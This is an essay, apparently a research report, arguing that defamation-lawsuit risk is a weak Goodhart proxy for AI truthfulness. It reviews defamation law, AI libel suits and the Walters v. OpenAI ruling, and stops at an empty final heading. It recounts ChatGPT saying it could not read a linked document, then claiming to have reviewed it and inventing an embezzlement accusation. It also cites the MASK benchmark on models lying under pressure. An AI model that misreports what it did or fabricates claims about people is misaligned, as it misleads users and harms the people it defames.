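# Litigation avoidance as a Goodhart proxy for AI truthfulness

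## Goodhart's law, truthfulness and defamation: what the argument claims

AI developers can face lawsuits when their systems make false statements about people or companies, which gives them a reason to reduce such statements. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. By this reasoning, the threat of lawsuits may not make AI systems more truthful overall, because a developer can lower its legal risk by fixing the few errors likely to reach a court and leaving most of its system's falsehoods as they were. This argument is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is partial.

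Defamation law covers only false statements that harm someone's reputation. In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of a small Australian town, threatened to sue OpenAI, according to Nolo's legal guide *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and Libel* (2023). *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had linked him to bribery and a prison term, when in fact he was the whistleblower. Now suppose that ChatGPT tells several thousand users that two drugs are safe to take together when they are not, or gives them the wrong date for a treaty. Neither error harms anyone's reputation, so nobody can sue for defamation. A patient who fell ill might have some other claim, but would first have to trace the illness to the chatbot's answer. The drug example is hypothetical, but *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception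 by language models, lists fabricated medical information among the harms that these systems already cause.

Researchers call both errors hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model generates and presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to training and evaluation that reward guessing. Developers grade their models much like students taking an exam in which a blank answer scores nothing but a guess may score. If that account is right, the invented crime and the wrong drug advice can have the same origin, although different people are in a position to complain about them.

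### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

A target is what one wants, in this case AI systems that make few false statements on any subject. A proxy is a measurable quantity that one pursues instead. The proxy here is litigation risk, the legal cost that a developer expects from its system's statements.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and began as a joke about monetary policy, as he recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he estimated how much money people would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and found the relationship quite stable. The Bank used this result as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending, since it could rely on interest rates alone if the demand for money was predictable. It dropped the controls in 1971. Over the next two years, bank lending and broad money (a measure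 that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the banks, which were now free to compete and raised the interest they paid on deposits so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed.

Other countries had similar trouble. Goodhart was struck that the worst failure was almost always in the relationship for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He made this the subject of a humorous footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the usual wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his 1997 recollection, the regularity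 simply collapses. The softer wording fits the original case better, because broad money did not become useless. It surged before inflation did, and most outside commentators in Britain concluded that it was the key indicator after all.

The version most people now quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on audit in British universities, and she came to the idea through a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces the sentence to page 308, where she is discussing examinations.

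The parallel with AI is loose in one respect, because the Bank of England deliberately chose a measure to guide its policy, while nobody chose litigation risk as a measure of AI accuracy. A plaintiff who sues over a crime that an AI invented wants a remedy for the false accusation. Litigation risk becomes a proxy for truthfulness only when people rely on lawsuits to make AI systems truthful.

### Truthfulness, honesty and refusal

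Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that everyday speech runs together. In their strictest form:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. A chatbot that falsely believes a mayor went to prison is honest but untruthful when it repeats the claim. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because an assessor can compare a statement with the world without working out what the system believes. They also worry that a rule of honesty alone would reward a system for acquiring convenient false beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers have no workable definition of honesty where they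 cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty and accuracy separately. It uses one prompt to elicit a model's belief and another to elicit a statement on the same matter while giving the model a reason to lie. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. Among the models tested, those with more training compute were more accurate but not reliably more honest, which suggests that the two properties can vary separately. A false statement about a prison term does the same damage to someone in Hood's position whether or not the model believes it.

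Evans and colleagues point out that a system that says nothing satisfies both definitions. They therefore want developers to raise both the probability that what the system states is true and the probability that it would state a given truth if asked. Refusing to answer helps with the first at the expense of the second.

Answering fewer questions can be worthwhile if it reduces errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewarded models for answering "I don't know" when uncertain. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. But the benefit depends on what triggers the refusal. A model that declines whenever it is unsure will make fewer errors about drugs and treaties as well as mayors, while one that declines whenever a particular name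 comes up will make fewer errors only about that person.

### What a defamation claim requires

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third party, that harms the reputation of an identifiable person or company. In the United States the plaintiff (the party who sues) typically has to establish the following:

- Publication: the statement reached at least one person other than the plaintiff.
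- Identification: the statement was about the plaintiff, and a reader could tell.
- Falsity: it asserted a fact, and the assertion was untrue.
- Harm to reputation: it would lower the plaintiff in other people's eyes.
- Fault: the defendant was careless, or worse.
- Damages: the plaintiff suffered a loss that money can compensate, although courts presume the loss for some kinds of accusation.

Nolo adds that no privilege may protect the statement, as it protects testimony in court, for example.

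The level of fault required depends on the plaintiff. A private person must show negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure, such as a politician or a celebrity, must show actual malice. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with spite.

Both grades of fault are hard to apply to software. Nolo's May 2023 guide doubted that a chatbot could know or neglect anything in the relevant sense. It called a claim against the chatbot's maker "a stretch", because the maker does not usually tell the software what to say, and considered people who publish a chatbot's output under their own names more likely defendants. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more confident in existing law and argues that the common law's general-purpose tools can govern AI without new statutes.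 On either view, a court assessing fault examines what people knew and what care they took, and a count of the system's errors is at most one piece of evidence on that.

Evans and colleagues also use the word "negligent", but much more broadly. They call a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have recognised this. Nobody has to be injured, so a false claim about a drug interaction can qualify as readily as an invented crime. They considered and rejected a standard limited to damaging falsehoods, partly because damage is expensive to prove and partly because the standard would miss people who never learn that the system misled them.

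### Litigation risk as a sum

For a single statement, litigation risk is the probability of a claim multiplied by what the claim would cost the developer in lawyers' fees, settlement or damages. For a whole system it is the sum over all statements:

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here pᵢ is the chance that statement i leads to a claim and cᵢ is the cost of that claim. As a hypothetical example, an invented conviction with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a $200,000 claim adds $200 to R. The wrong treaty date adds nothing if it has no chance of producing a claim, however many people read it.

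Truthfulness should instead be measured by F, the number of falsehoods among the same statements. If nobody is trying to reduce R specifically, R and F probably move together, because a system that makes things up less often will also make up fewer crimes. This is a sensible reason to hope that lawsuits will improve AI. But if a developer reduces the largest terms in R one at a time, R can fall a lot while F barely changes. People also sometimes sue over true statements and lose, and the defence still costs money, so a developer can lower R without changing F at all by suppressing accurate but unflattering answers.

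### The argument in numbered steps

1. Developers respond to litigation risk.
2. That risk covers a small and unrepresentative share of their systems' false statements.
3. A developer can lower the risk without making its system more truthful.
4. So pressure on litigation risk need not improve truthfulness.

The most direct evidence on premise 1 is what developers have done after complaints and legal threats, such as using name filters, which block any answer containing a listed name. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute makes a broader claim in the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, that current incentives favour lower liability and higher profit over truthfulness. But developers also respond to incentives other than liability. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks on which models compete, and customers presumably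 dislike wrong answers whether or not anyone can sue. So a fall in errors after a lawsuit would not by itself show that the lawsuit caused it.

Premise 2 makes two claims, and the second matters more. An opinion poll can work despite reaching a tiny share of voters, because the pollster picks them at random. Lawsuits, however, select for falsehoods with an identifiable victim who finds out, suffers harm and can afford a lawyer. Comparing the cases people have brought with surveys of the errors models make would test this premise. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* reports that "ethical violations" account for 6% of hallucinations in some analyses, which gives a rough indication of scale. That category also includes bad refund advice and misstatements of law, so the defamatory share would be smaller. The figure does not measure how often such errors occur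 in ordinary use.

False legal citations are a well-documented error that defames no one. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites evaluations in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries, and commercial research tools that look up documents before answering did so on 17% to 33%. The rate of invented citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. When courts have punished these errors, they have sanctioned the lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed the citations. This pattern would be expected if premise 2 were true, but also if citations were simply hard to get right, so it supports the premise only weakly.

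Premise 3 depends on whether a developer can tell in advance which errors are dangerous. If it can, a patch (a fix limited to one name, claim or complaint) is enough. Otherwise, it has to improve its system's statements about people generally, and perhaps about everything. Name filters are evidence that narrow fixes exist, and court rulings on reasonable care bear on whether such fixes, or warnings to users, reduce liability. The work on rewarding "I don't know" instead supports general improvement, because it describes a general remedy whose drawbacks look tolerable for a developer.

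The argument concludes only that lawsuits "need not improve" truthfulness, which is compatible with their often doing some good. The stronger conclusion, that they do not improve it, depends on two further claims: that narrow fixes are cheaper than general accuracy work (training, retrieval or checking that lowers false statements across subjects), and that developers choose them for that reason. A numerical model can show when a cost-minimising developer would do so. The record of doctors, newspapers and online platforms under legal pressure is evidence on whether institutions behave this way in practice. Dickinson similarly thinks that hasty regulation can push innovation out of contested domains into others that are merely "more legally tolerable". The argument about lawsuits applies this idea to a developer's effort on accuracy, which would go wherever errors are expensive.

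The argument draws on three fields. Premise 2 rests mainly on defamation law, the idea of a developer that weighs expected costs comes from economics, and the explanation of why models err and much of the evidence on how to fix them come from machine learning. Searches of machine-learning preprints found no study that tests the argument directly, though one may exist in the legal literature or in developers' own files. Such a study would have to measure a system's errors about people who could sue and its errors on everything else, before and after a legal threat, and compare the changes with those in a system whose developer had received no threat.

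## Which false statements become lawsuits

To become a defamation suit, a false statement must concern an identifiable living person or a company, damage that subject's reputation, and reach someone other than the subject. The subject must then learn of it, blame the developer, have the money for a lawyer, and file a legally viable claim.

William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described the middle stages, in which injuries turn into disputes, as "naming, blaming, claiming" in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81). Naming means recognising that an experience was harmful, blaming means holding someone else responsible for it, and claiming means asking that person or organisation for a remedy. On their account, a dispute begins only if the other side rejects the claim at least in part, so many people make claims without going to court.

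### From a falsehood to a filed claim

Publication, the requirement that a third party see the statement, excludes fewer falsehoods than one might expect. The law firm Quinn Emanuel advises in *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) that one user can be enough if the law treats the AI company as the speaker. OpenAI disputed this in a suit by the radio host Mark Walters, describing ChatGPT as a private drafting tool whose users own what it writes, according to Knowing Machines' *walters v openai*. The Georgia court let the case go ahead in January 2024, but OpenAI later won on other grounds.

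Proving publication is harder, because the developer holds the records of who asked what. The activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google, alleges that its AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. He got that number from Google's AI, which Google says is an unreliable source (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026).

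Naming probably keeps far more falsehoods out of court, since most people never find out what a chatbot has told strangers about them. Those who do often hear it from someone who believed it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned in December 2025 that a Google summary called him a convicted sex offender, when a First Nation confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. In Utah, a man named Murray alleges that strangers questioned him in shops and petrol stations about sex crimes that Google's AI had invented, and that his cleaners stopped coming after their mother heard the story, according to the complaint excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026).

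A person who is falsely accused may never find out, because a customer who reads the accusation can hire someone else without saying why. Searching for their own name may not reveal it either. A Google spokesperson told reporters in the MacIsaac affair that the company's summaries are "dynamic and frequently changing", so the person may see a correct answer on the same day that a customer sees a false one.

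People do not automatically blame the developer for an AI's false statement. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Google's summaries about James Keene, an author and former FBI informant, cited a Wikipedia page for his supposed life sentence, although the page contained no such claim. A reader could easily have blamed Wikipedia, just as Murray could have blamed the neighbours who spread the story.

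The cost of suing then deters some of the people who do blame the developer. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, dropped his threatened suit against OpenAI mainly because of the cost, according to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a survey of five disputes by the Taiwanese news outlet 報新聞. The outlet's reputation-management service compiled the survey and has a reason to stress how hard it is to sue, but the survey takes this point from an Australian newspaper's report.

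Whether a false statement can support a lawsuit depends on the elements of defamation, and Quinn Emanuel considers fault the largest obstacle. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* advises plaintiffs' lawyers to look for real-world harm, readers who relied on the statement, repeated errors and evidence that the company knew about them. Few people who discover a single false answer about themselves will have all of these.

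Some people with a possible claim do not sue. US senator Marsha Blackburn publicly accused a Google model of inventing crimes about her, but had not sued when The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?* appeared. In the same article, Nina Brown, a media law scholar at Syracuse University, predicts that technology companies will try to settle any claim they might lose before it reaches court. Such settlements are part of a developer's litigation risk because they cost it money, but they leave no public record. A count of lawsuits therefore understates the number of claims, and the people who settled privately may differ from those who sued.

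### How small the fraction becomes

The chance that a false statement leads to a lawsuit is the product of its chances of passing each stage, given that it passed the one before. Nobody has measured these chances, so the figures below are invented for illustration, starting from a million false statements.

| Stage | Invented chance of passing | Falsehoods left |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns an identifiable living person or a company | 10% | 100,000 |
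| Damages the subject's reputation | 5% | 5,000 |
| Someone else sees it | 80% | 4,000 |
| Subject learns of it | 2% | 80 |
| Subject blames the developer and can pay a lawyer | 10% | 8 |
| Claim is viable | 25% | 2 |
| Subject files | 50% | 1 |

On these figures, one falsehood in a million leads to a suit. If one subject in five learned of the falsehood, rather than one in fifty, there would be ten suits per million. But the true fraction may well be lower than one in a million. Suppose that AI systems make 100 million false statements a year to American users, which is another invented figure. One in a million would give 100 suits a year, but plaintiffs in the United States have filed about nine over generated text in roughly three years.

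The size of the fraction matters less than how much the chances vary from one subject to another. Suppose a chatbot invents the same fraud conviction for two people. One is a building contractor who has a lawyer, a ledger of cancelled orders, and customers who look her up before they sign. If she has an even chance at each of the last four stages, the probability that she sues is 1 in 16. The other is a retired man with few savings and no customers. If he has a 1% chance of finding out, a 5% chance of blaming the developer and affording a lawyer, a 10% chance of having a viable claim and an even chance of filing it, the probability that he sues is 1 in 40,000. The contractor is 2,500 times as likely to sue over the same error, and a developer could guess in advance that she is much more likely to do so.

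### What the stages exclude

Some kinds of falsehood have almost no chance of producing a defamation suit, however many people believe them:

- Errors about science, medicine and history that accuse nobody.
- Falsehoods about the dead. In the United States and England, a dead person's family generally cannot sue for damage to that person's reputation.
- Falsehoods about large groups. If a chatbot claims that accountants routinely steal from their clients, no single accountant can usually show that the statement was about them.
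- Flattering falsehoods. A surgeon whom a chatbot credits with training she never had suffers no harm to her reputation, although her patients may suffer for it.
- Damaging statements to one user that the subject never hears about. These may meet every legal requirement, but nobody is in a position to complain.

Medical errors can still lead to lawsuits on grounds other than defamation. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* mentions another suit, in which a man from Washington state blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a mental health crisis. But both men allege that the chatbot caused them severe injury. Someone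 who took useless advice and recovered anyway would have little to sue over, and might never learn that the advice was wrong.

### The cases so far

Eugene Volokh, a US law professor, tracks defamation suits over AI output on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. In mid-2026 he knew of nine in the United States and others in Norway and Germany, and he added a Chinese case in his post *Large Libel Models Decision in China*. The post gives no details of the Norwegian case, so the table below leaves it out.

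The table contains nine US suits over generated text, which matches his total. It also includes two claims that fit the category only loosely. In India, the news agency ANI has brought a copyright claim and also complains that ChatGPT attributed invented material to it. In the United States, an anonymous woman has brought a class action over sexualised images that xAI's chatbot, Grok, allegedly made from her photographs. She argues that the images falsely implied she had posed for them.

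| Plaintiff | Product | Alleged falsehood | Filed | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, radio host (US) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | He embezzled from a gun-rights group | June or July 2023 | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Jeffery Battle, aerospace educator (US) | Bing (Microsoft) | He was a convicted terrorist | July 2023 | Court sent it to arbitration, October 2024 |
| ANI, news agency (India) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | ANI had published an interview that never took place | November 2024 | Pending in February 2026 |
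| Wolf River Electric, solar contractor (US) | AI Overviews (Google) | The state was suing it for deceptive sales | March 2025 | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| Robby Starbuck, activist (US) | Meta AI (Meta) | He took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | April 2025 | Parties settled, August 2025 |
| James Keene, author (US) | AI Overviews (Google) | He was serving life for three murders | By September 2025 | Part of the claim survived, September 2026; Keene amended it in October |
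| Robby Starbuck, activist (US) | Bard and Gemini (Google) | He had a criminal record and had committed sexual assault | October 2025 | Judge refused to dismiss it, July 2026 |
| Anonymous woman, for a class (US) | Grok (xAI) | She had posed for sexualised photographs | January 2026 | Early stages in February 2026 |
| Ashley MacIsaac, musician (Canada) | AI Overviews (Google) | He was a convicted sex offender | February 2026 | MacIsaac ended it, July 2026 |
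| Murray, private individual (US) | AI Overviews (Google) | He faced sex crime allegations | By May 2026 | Moved to federal court, May 2026 |
| Sergii Grybniak, entrepreneur (US) | Google AI (Google) | A court had found that he committed fraud | By mid-2026 | No ruling known |
| Sergii Grybniak, entrepreneur (US) | Grok (xAI) | The same | By mid-2026 | No ruling known |
| Two local publishers (Germany) | AI Overviews (Google) | They had links to scams | By June 2026 | Munich court ruled against Google, which said it would appeal |
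| Li Xiaoliang, lawyer (China) | AI search answers (Baidu) | He had received a three-year prison sentence | Before March 2026 | Li won on appeal, March 2026, and sought enforcement |

The law firm Haynes Boone says the Walters suit was filed in June 2023, while another firm, Quinn Emanuel, says July. For the Munich case, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes the alleged link to scams, and *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026) covers the planned appeal.

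The most recent news in the table comes from existing cases. On 29 July 2026, MacIsaac filed a notice to end his suit (Powless, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026). On 14 October, Keene filed an amended complaint, adding statements that allegedly appeared in Google's summaries as late as 28 September (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026).

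Twelve of the fourteen suits concern an alleged crime, fraud or other trouble with the law. The two exceptions are the suits by the Indian and anonymous plaintiffs. Such allegations would be much less common in a survey of ordinary hallucinations, because even the broad category of "ethical violations" makes up only a small share of hallucinations in the taxonomy cited earlier.

Seven of the suits are against Google, and at least five of those concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. One explanation is that Overviews reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. A customer searching for a company's phone number may read a false claim about the company and then mention it to the company. But Google's search engine has so many users that it might attract this many complaints even if each summary were no more likely than a chatbot's answer to produce one.

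Courts have awarded only small sums so far. 報新聞 found no award of damages in any of the five disputes it checked up to 15 November 2026. The Chinese court ordered Baidu to apologise but refused Li compensation because he had not produced enough evidence of financial loss or distress. For now, developers in these cases mostly pay lawyers' fees and settlements, and they risk a large award later.

### Three kinds of error

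Google's AI Overview stated that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor with about 200 employees, was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed, and the company alleges that the sources Google cited did not support the claim. Customers who saw the statement cancelled their contracts. According to The Daily Upside, founder Justin Nielsen told *The New York Times* that customers who see such a warning sign are almost impossible to win back.

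The company's figures for its loss vary widely. Quinn Emanuel describes documented cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and a total claim of between $110 million and $210 million. 報新聞, citing a federal court order, reports that a letter served with the complaint put the damage in 2024 at $24.7 million. Most individuals could not show even the smallest of these losses. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a judge returned it to the state court because Google had acted too late. No court had reported a decision on the defamation claim itself by mid-November 2026.

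Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator who calls himself the Aerospace Professor, sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023 after its Bing search engine confused him with Jeffrey Battle, who pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. Bing described the educator's career and then added, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The summary combined accurate facts about two different men. Microsoft persuaded the court to send the dispute to arbitration, a private process that may never produce a public ruling. The same mistake could happen to anyone who shares a name with a criminal, but most of them would have to learn of it before they could sue.

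Sergii Grybniak's complaint is about exaggeration. He and his company, Opporty, raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors by selling a crypto token. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accused him of fraud and of failing to register the offering. A federal court ruled against him on registration but found that the facts on fraud were in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid a $100,000 penalty. Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and Grok told users a federal court had held him responsible for fraud or deception, and that they continued to do so after he told the companies behind them about the error. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh concludes that the SEC accused Grybniak of fraud but that, as best he can tell, no court found that Grybniak had committed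 fraud and Grybniak never admitted it.

Grybniak's two suits are some evidence against a crude version of premise 2, which holds that only wild inventions lead to lawsuits. A summary that turns an accusation into a finding is a subtle error, and newspapers face claims over the same mistake. To prevent such errors, a developer would need to make its system report court documents more accurately in general, which would help users who had never heard of Grybniak. But no one would sue over a subtle error about a chemistry paper.

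### Whether lawsuits favour the famous

Fame helps at several stages, though the threat of lawsuits may not protect mainly celebrities. People ask chatbots about well-known figures more often, so there are more false answers to find and more acquaintances to report them. Famous people are also more likely to have money for a lawyer, and their public complaints can embarrass a company into responding. Starbuck and Meta settled within four months of his suit.

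US law makes it harder for famous people to win defamation suits, because a public figure must prove actual malice and not just negligence. The rule can apply to people known for just one thing. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that Google argued Keene, whose story became a television series, is a "limited public figure", and Bot Mutiny reports that he must now prove actual malice.

Complaining to the company may make this test easier to meet. Writing about Starbuck's claim in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh argues that the company's knowledge matters, not the AI's, so continuing to publish a statement after staff learn it is false might meet the test. Keene alleges that he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised. Quinn Emanuel is more cautious because courts usually assess fault at the time of publication. But an AI system can publish the same falsehood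 again after a complaint, when the company already knows about it. A famous person with a lawyer is well placed to create a record of complaints, but so is any business that notices the problem.

The table lists twelve separate plaintiffs. Four of them (Walters, Starbuck, Keene and MacIsaac) had a public following before they sued. Most of the rest, including a solar contractor, a Chinese lawyer and a man whom the SEC had prosecuted, were little known outside their own trade or town. Four in twelve is far above the share of famous people in the population, but it may not be far above their share of the questions that users ask about people, which nobody appears to have published. The cases support a modest claim that fame raises the odds of a lawsuit, but they also show that plaintiffs don't need to be famous. Fame also doesn't guarantee a lawsuit, since Blackburn had not sued and Hood, a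 mayor with worldwide press coverage, gave up over the cost.

Nearly all the plaintiffs, famous or not, rely on their reputations to earn a living. A false accusation threatens the income of a solar contractor, a fiddler, a lawyer or a radio host, which gives them a strong motive to sue. Their work also makes them more likely to learn of the accusation, because a customer or concert organiser may confront them about it before cancelling.

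People must also be able to afford to sue. Hood's experience shows how much the price of a lawyer matters, even when the accusation is striking and easy to disprove. In the United States, some lawyers work for a share of the award, which lets plaintiffs with little cash sue, but these lawyers look for claims large enough to be worth the risk.

Provable loss makes a claim larger, and it matters most for plaintiffs who are not famous. Quinn Emanuel notes that if a statement involves a matter of public concern, even a private plaintiff may need to prove actual malice before a court will presume damage. Most plaintiffs will therefore have to show what they lost because of the falsehood. Wolf River can point to cancelled contracts, which UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) also stresses, and Murray alleges lost clients and a growing threat of bankruptcy. Walters testified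 that he had suffered no actual damage, which was one reason he lost.

People can file without such evidence, as Walters did. Keene's amended complaint gives no figure for specific financial losses, and its general demand is $2.5 million in one place and apparently $250 million in another. Still, a developer trying to predict which falsehoods would cost it most would learn more from knowing whether the subject had customers to lose than whether the subject was famous.

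## What courts have treated as lowering liability

A developer that wants to lower its litigation risk needs to know what courts will count in its favour. One can therefore read each ruling as a scoring rule that turns a developer's conduct into a legal cost. Such a rule promotes truthfulness only if the conduct that lowers the cost also makes answers truer.

Courts have given developers little guidance so far. Of the US suits in the table above, only Walters v. OpenAI has ended in a judgment on whether the developer was liable. The German and Chinese rulings apply different law, and the German one is preliminary.

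### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun news site and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. It correctly summarised the passages he first pasted in. In a new conversation he gave it only a link, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When he sent the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document and described a suit over embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. When he tried once more, it named the defendant as Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's.

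This account comes from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), so it is one party's version, but the main facts were not in dispute. Riehl already had the real complaint and a press release about it. Within about an hour and a half he knew the accusation was false, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error. Walters did not ask for a correction, and OpenAI says it first heard of the mistake when he sued.

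On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason decided for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim:

- Meaning: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of actual facts.
- Fault: Walters had not shown negligence. As a public figure he also had to show actual malice, and he had not done that either.
- Damages: Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

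The court relied heavily on warnings in its finding on meaning. A line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the terms of use advised users to check its answers. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped in September 2021. Such warnings can reduce harm if they lead readers to check, but they do not make any answer truer, so the false statement about Walters would count towards F, the number of falsehoods, with or without them.

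OpenAI's expert also pointed to "contradictions and other red flags" in the output, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. ChatGPT had said that it could not read the document and then summarised it anyway, and the inconsistency helped OpenAI because it made the summary harder to believe. This creates an odd incentive, because a more consistent fabrication would have been riskier for OpenAI as well as for Walters.

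The ruling also depended heavily on who was using ChatGPT. Riehl had seen it make things up before, and he had the real complaint to compare with the summary. A customer looking up a contractor has neither advantage. In a post on the media law blog Inforrm a year after the ruling, the lawyer Nataly Tedone (2026) doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers this much weight as people come to trust AI more. If she is right, a developer that improves its product may find each remaining error harder to excuse, because more users will believe it.

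### How the court judged OpenAI's care

The finding on fault better supports the idea that lawsuits can improve accuracy. To prove negligence, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI had fallen short. He offered no evidence on either point. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, reported that the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination", and Walters did not rebut him. The work White described included training the model on very large amounts of data and then adjusting it with human feedback. These methods can reduce errors about drugs and treaties as well as errors about people such as Walters.

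At least one court has credited a developer for work on accuracy in general, which is evidence against a strong version of premise 3, the claim that a developer can lower its risk without making its system more truthful. But the court gave credit for effort and for being ahead of the industry, and a developer could meet both standards while its system still made many errors. OpenAI's brief also mentioned that its models top various benchmarks. If Kalai and colleagues are right that common benchmarks reward guessing, a high score is weak evidence of how careful a developer has been to avoid falsehoods.

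Loeb & Loeb report that the judge treated OpenAI's extensive disclosures about hallucination as a further reason not to find it negligent. The judge thus used the warning under the chat box both to interpret the answer and to assess how careful OpenAI had been.

Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that invents false statements about people. Judge Cason rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, which makes a defendant pay no matter how careful it was. She reasoned that a company could not operate a large language model at all under that rule. White had reported that no developer could check the accuracy of answers as the system generated them.

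Walters could not prove actual malice because nobody at OpenAI had seen the answer about him before Riehl did, so nobody there could have known it was false. This test gives developers little reason to look for individual errors about public figures. But once someone complains, Volokh expects the company to take prompt, reasonable steps to stop the falsehood, as he writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*. A patch limited to that falsehood would probably count. Volokh also thinks private individuals could sue over a negligently designed system if they can prove their losses, which would give developers more reason to improve the system as a whole.

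### Calvert and Goldman on the incentives

Clay Calvert approves of the ruling in *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. He argues that it encourages companies to warn users repeatedly and to do as much research and training as they can to reduce falsehoods. He adds that it encourages journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them, since a newspaper that repeated the accusation would be easier to sue.

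In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman is less sure how much we can learn from the ruling, because the claim was so weak. He says that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, suits of this kind are "moot". He also notes that OpenAI, as the biggest company in the field, in effect sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may struggle to.

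The two views are compatible, but Goldman's point about disclaimers weakens Calvert's conclusion. Each of Judge Cason's grounds was sufficient on its own, so OpenAI would have won on the meaning of the answer even if it had done nothing about hallucination. Accuracy work adds legal protection only where warnings might fail, for example because the reader had no reason to doubt the answer. Warnings also cost far less. OpenAI presumably had commercial reasons to reduce hallucinations anyway, in which case the court gave it credit for work that the threat of lawsuits had not caused.

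Winning was also expensive. Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms. He expects later cases to cost more because the parties will have to argue about industry standards, including what the industry is and whether a developer should have adopted newer methods. A developer therefore has some reason to prevent even suits it would win, but that reason applies only to statements that might lead someone to sue.

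### Starbuck v. Google

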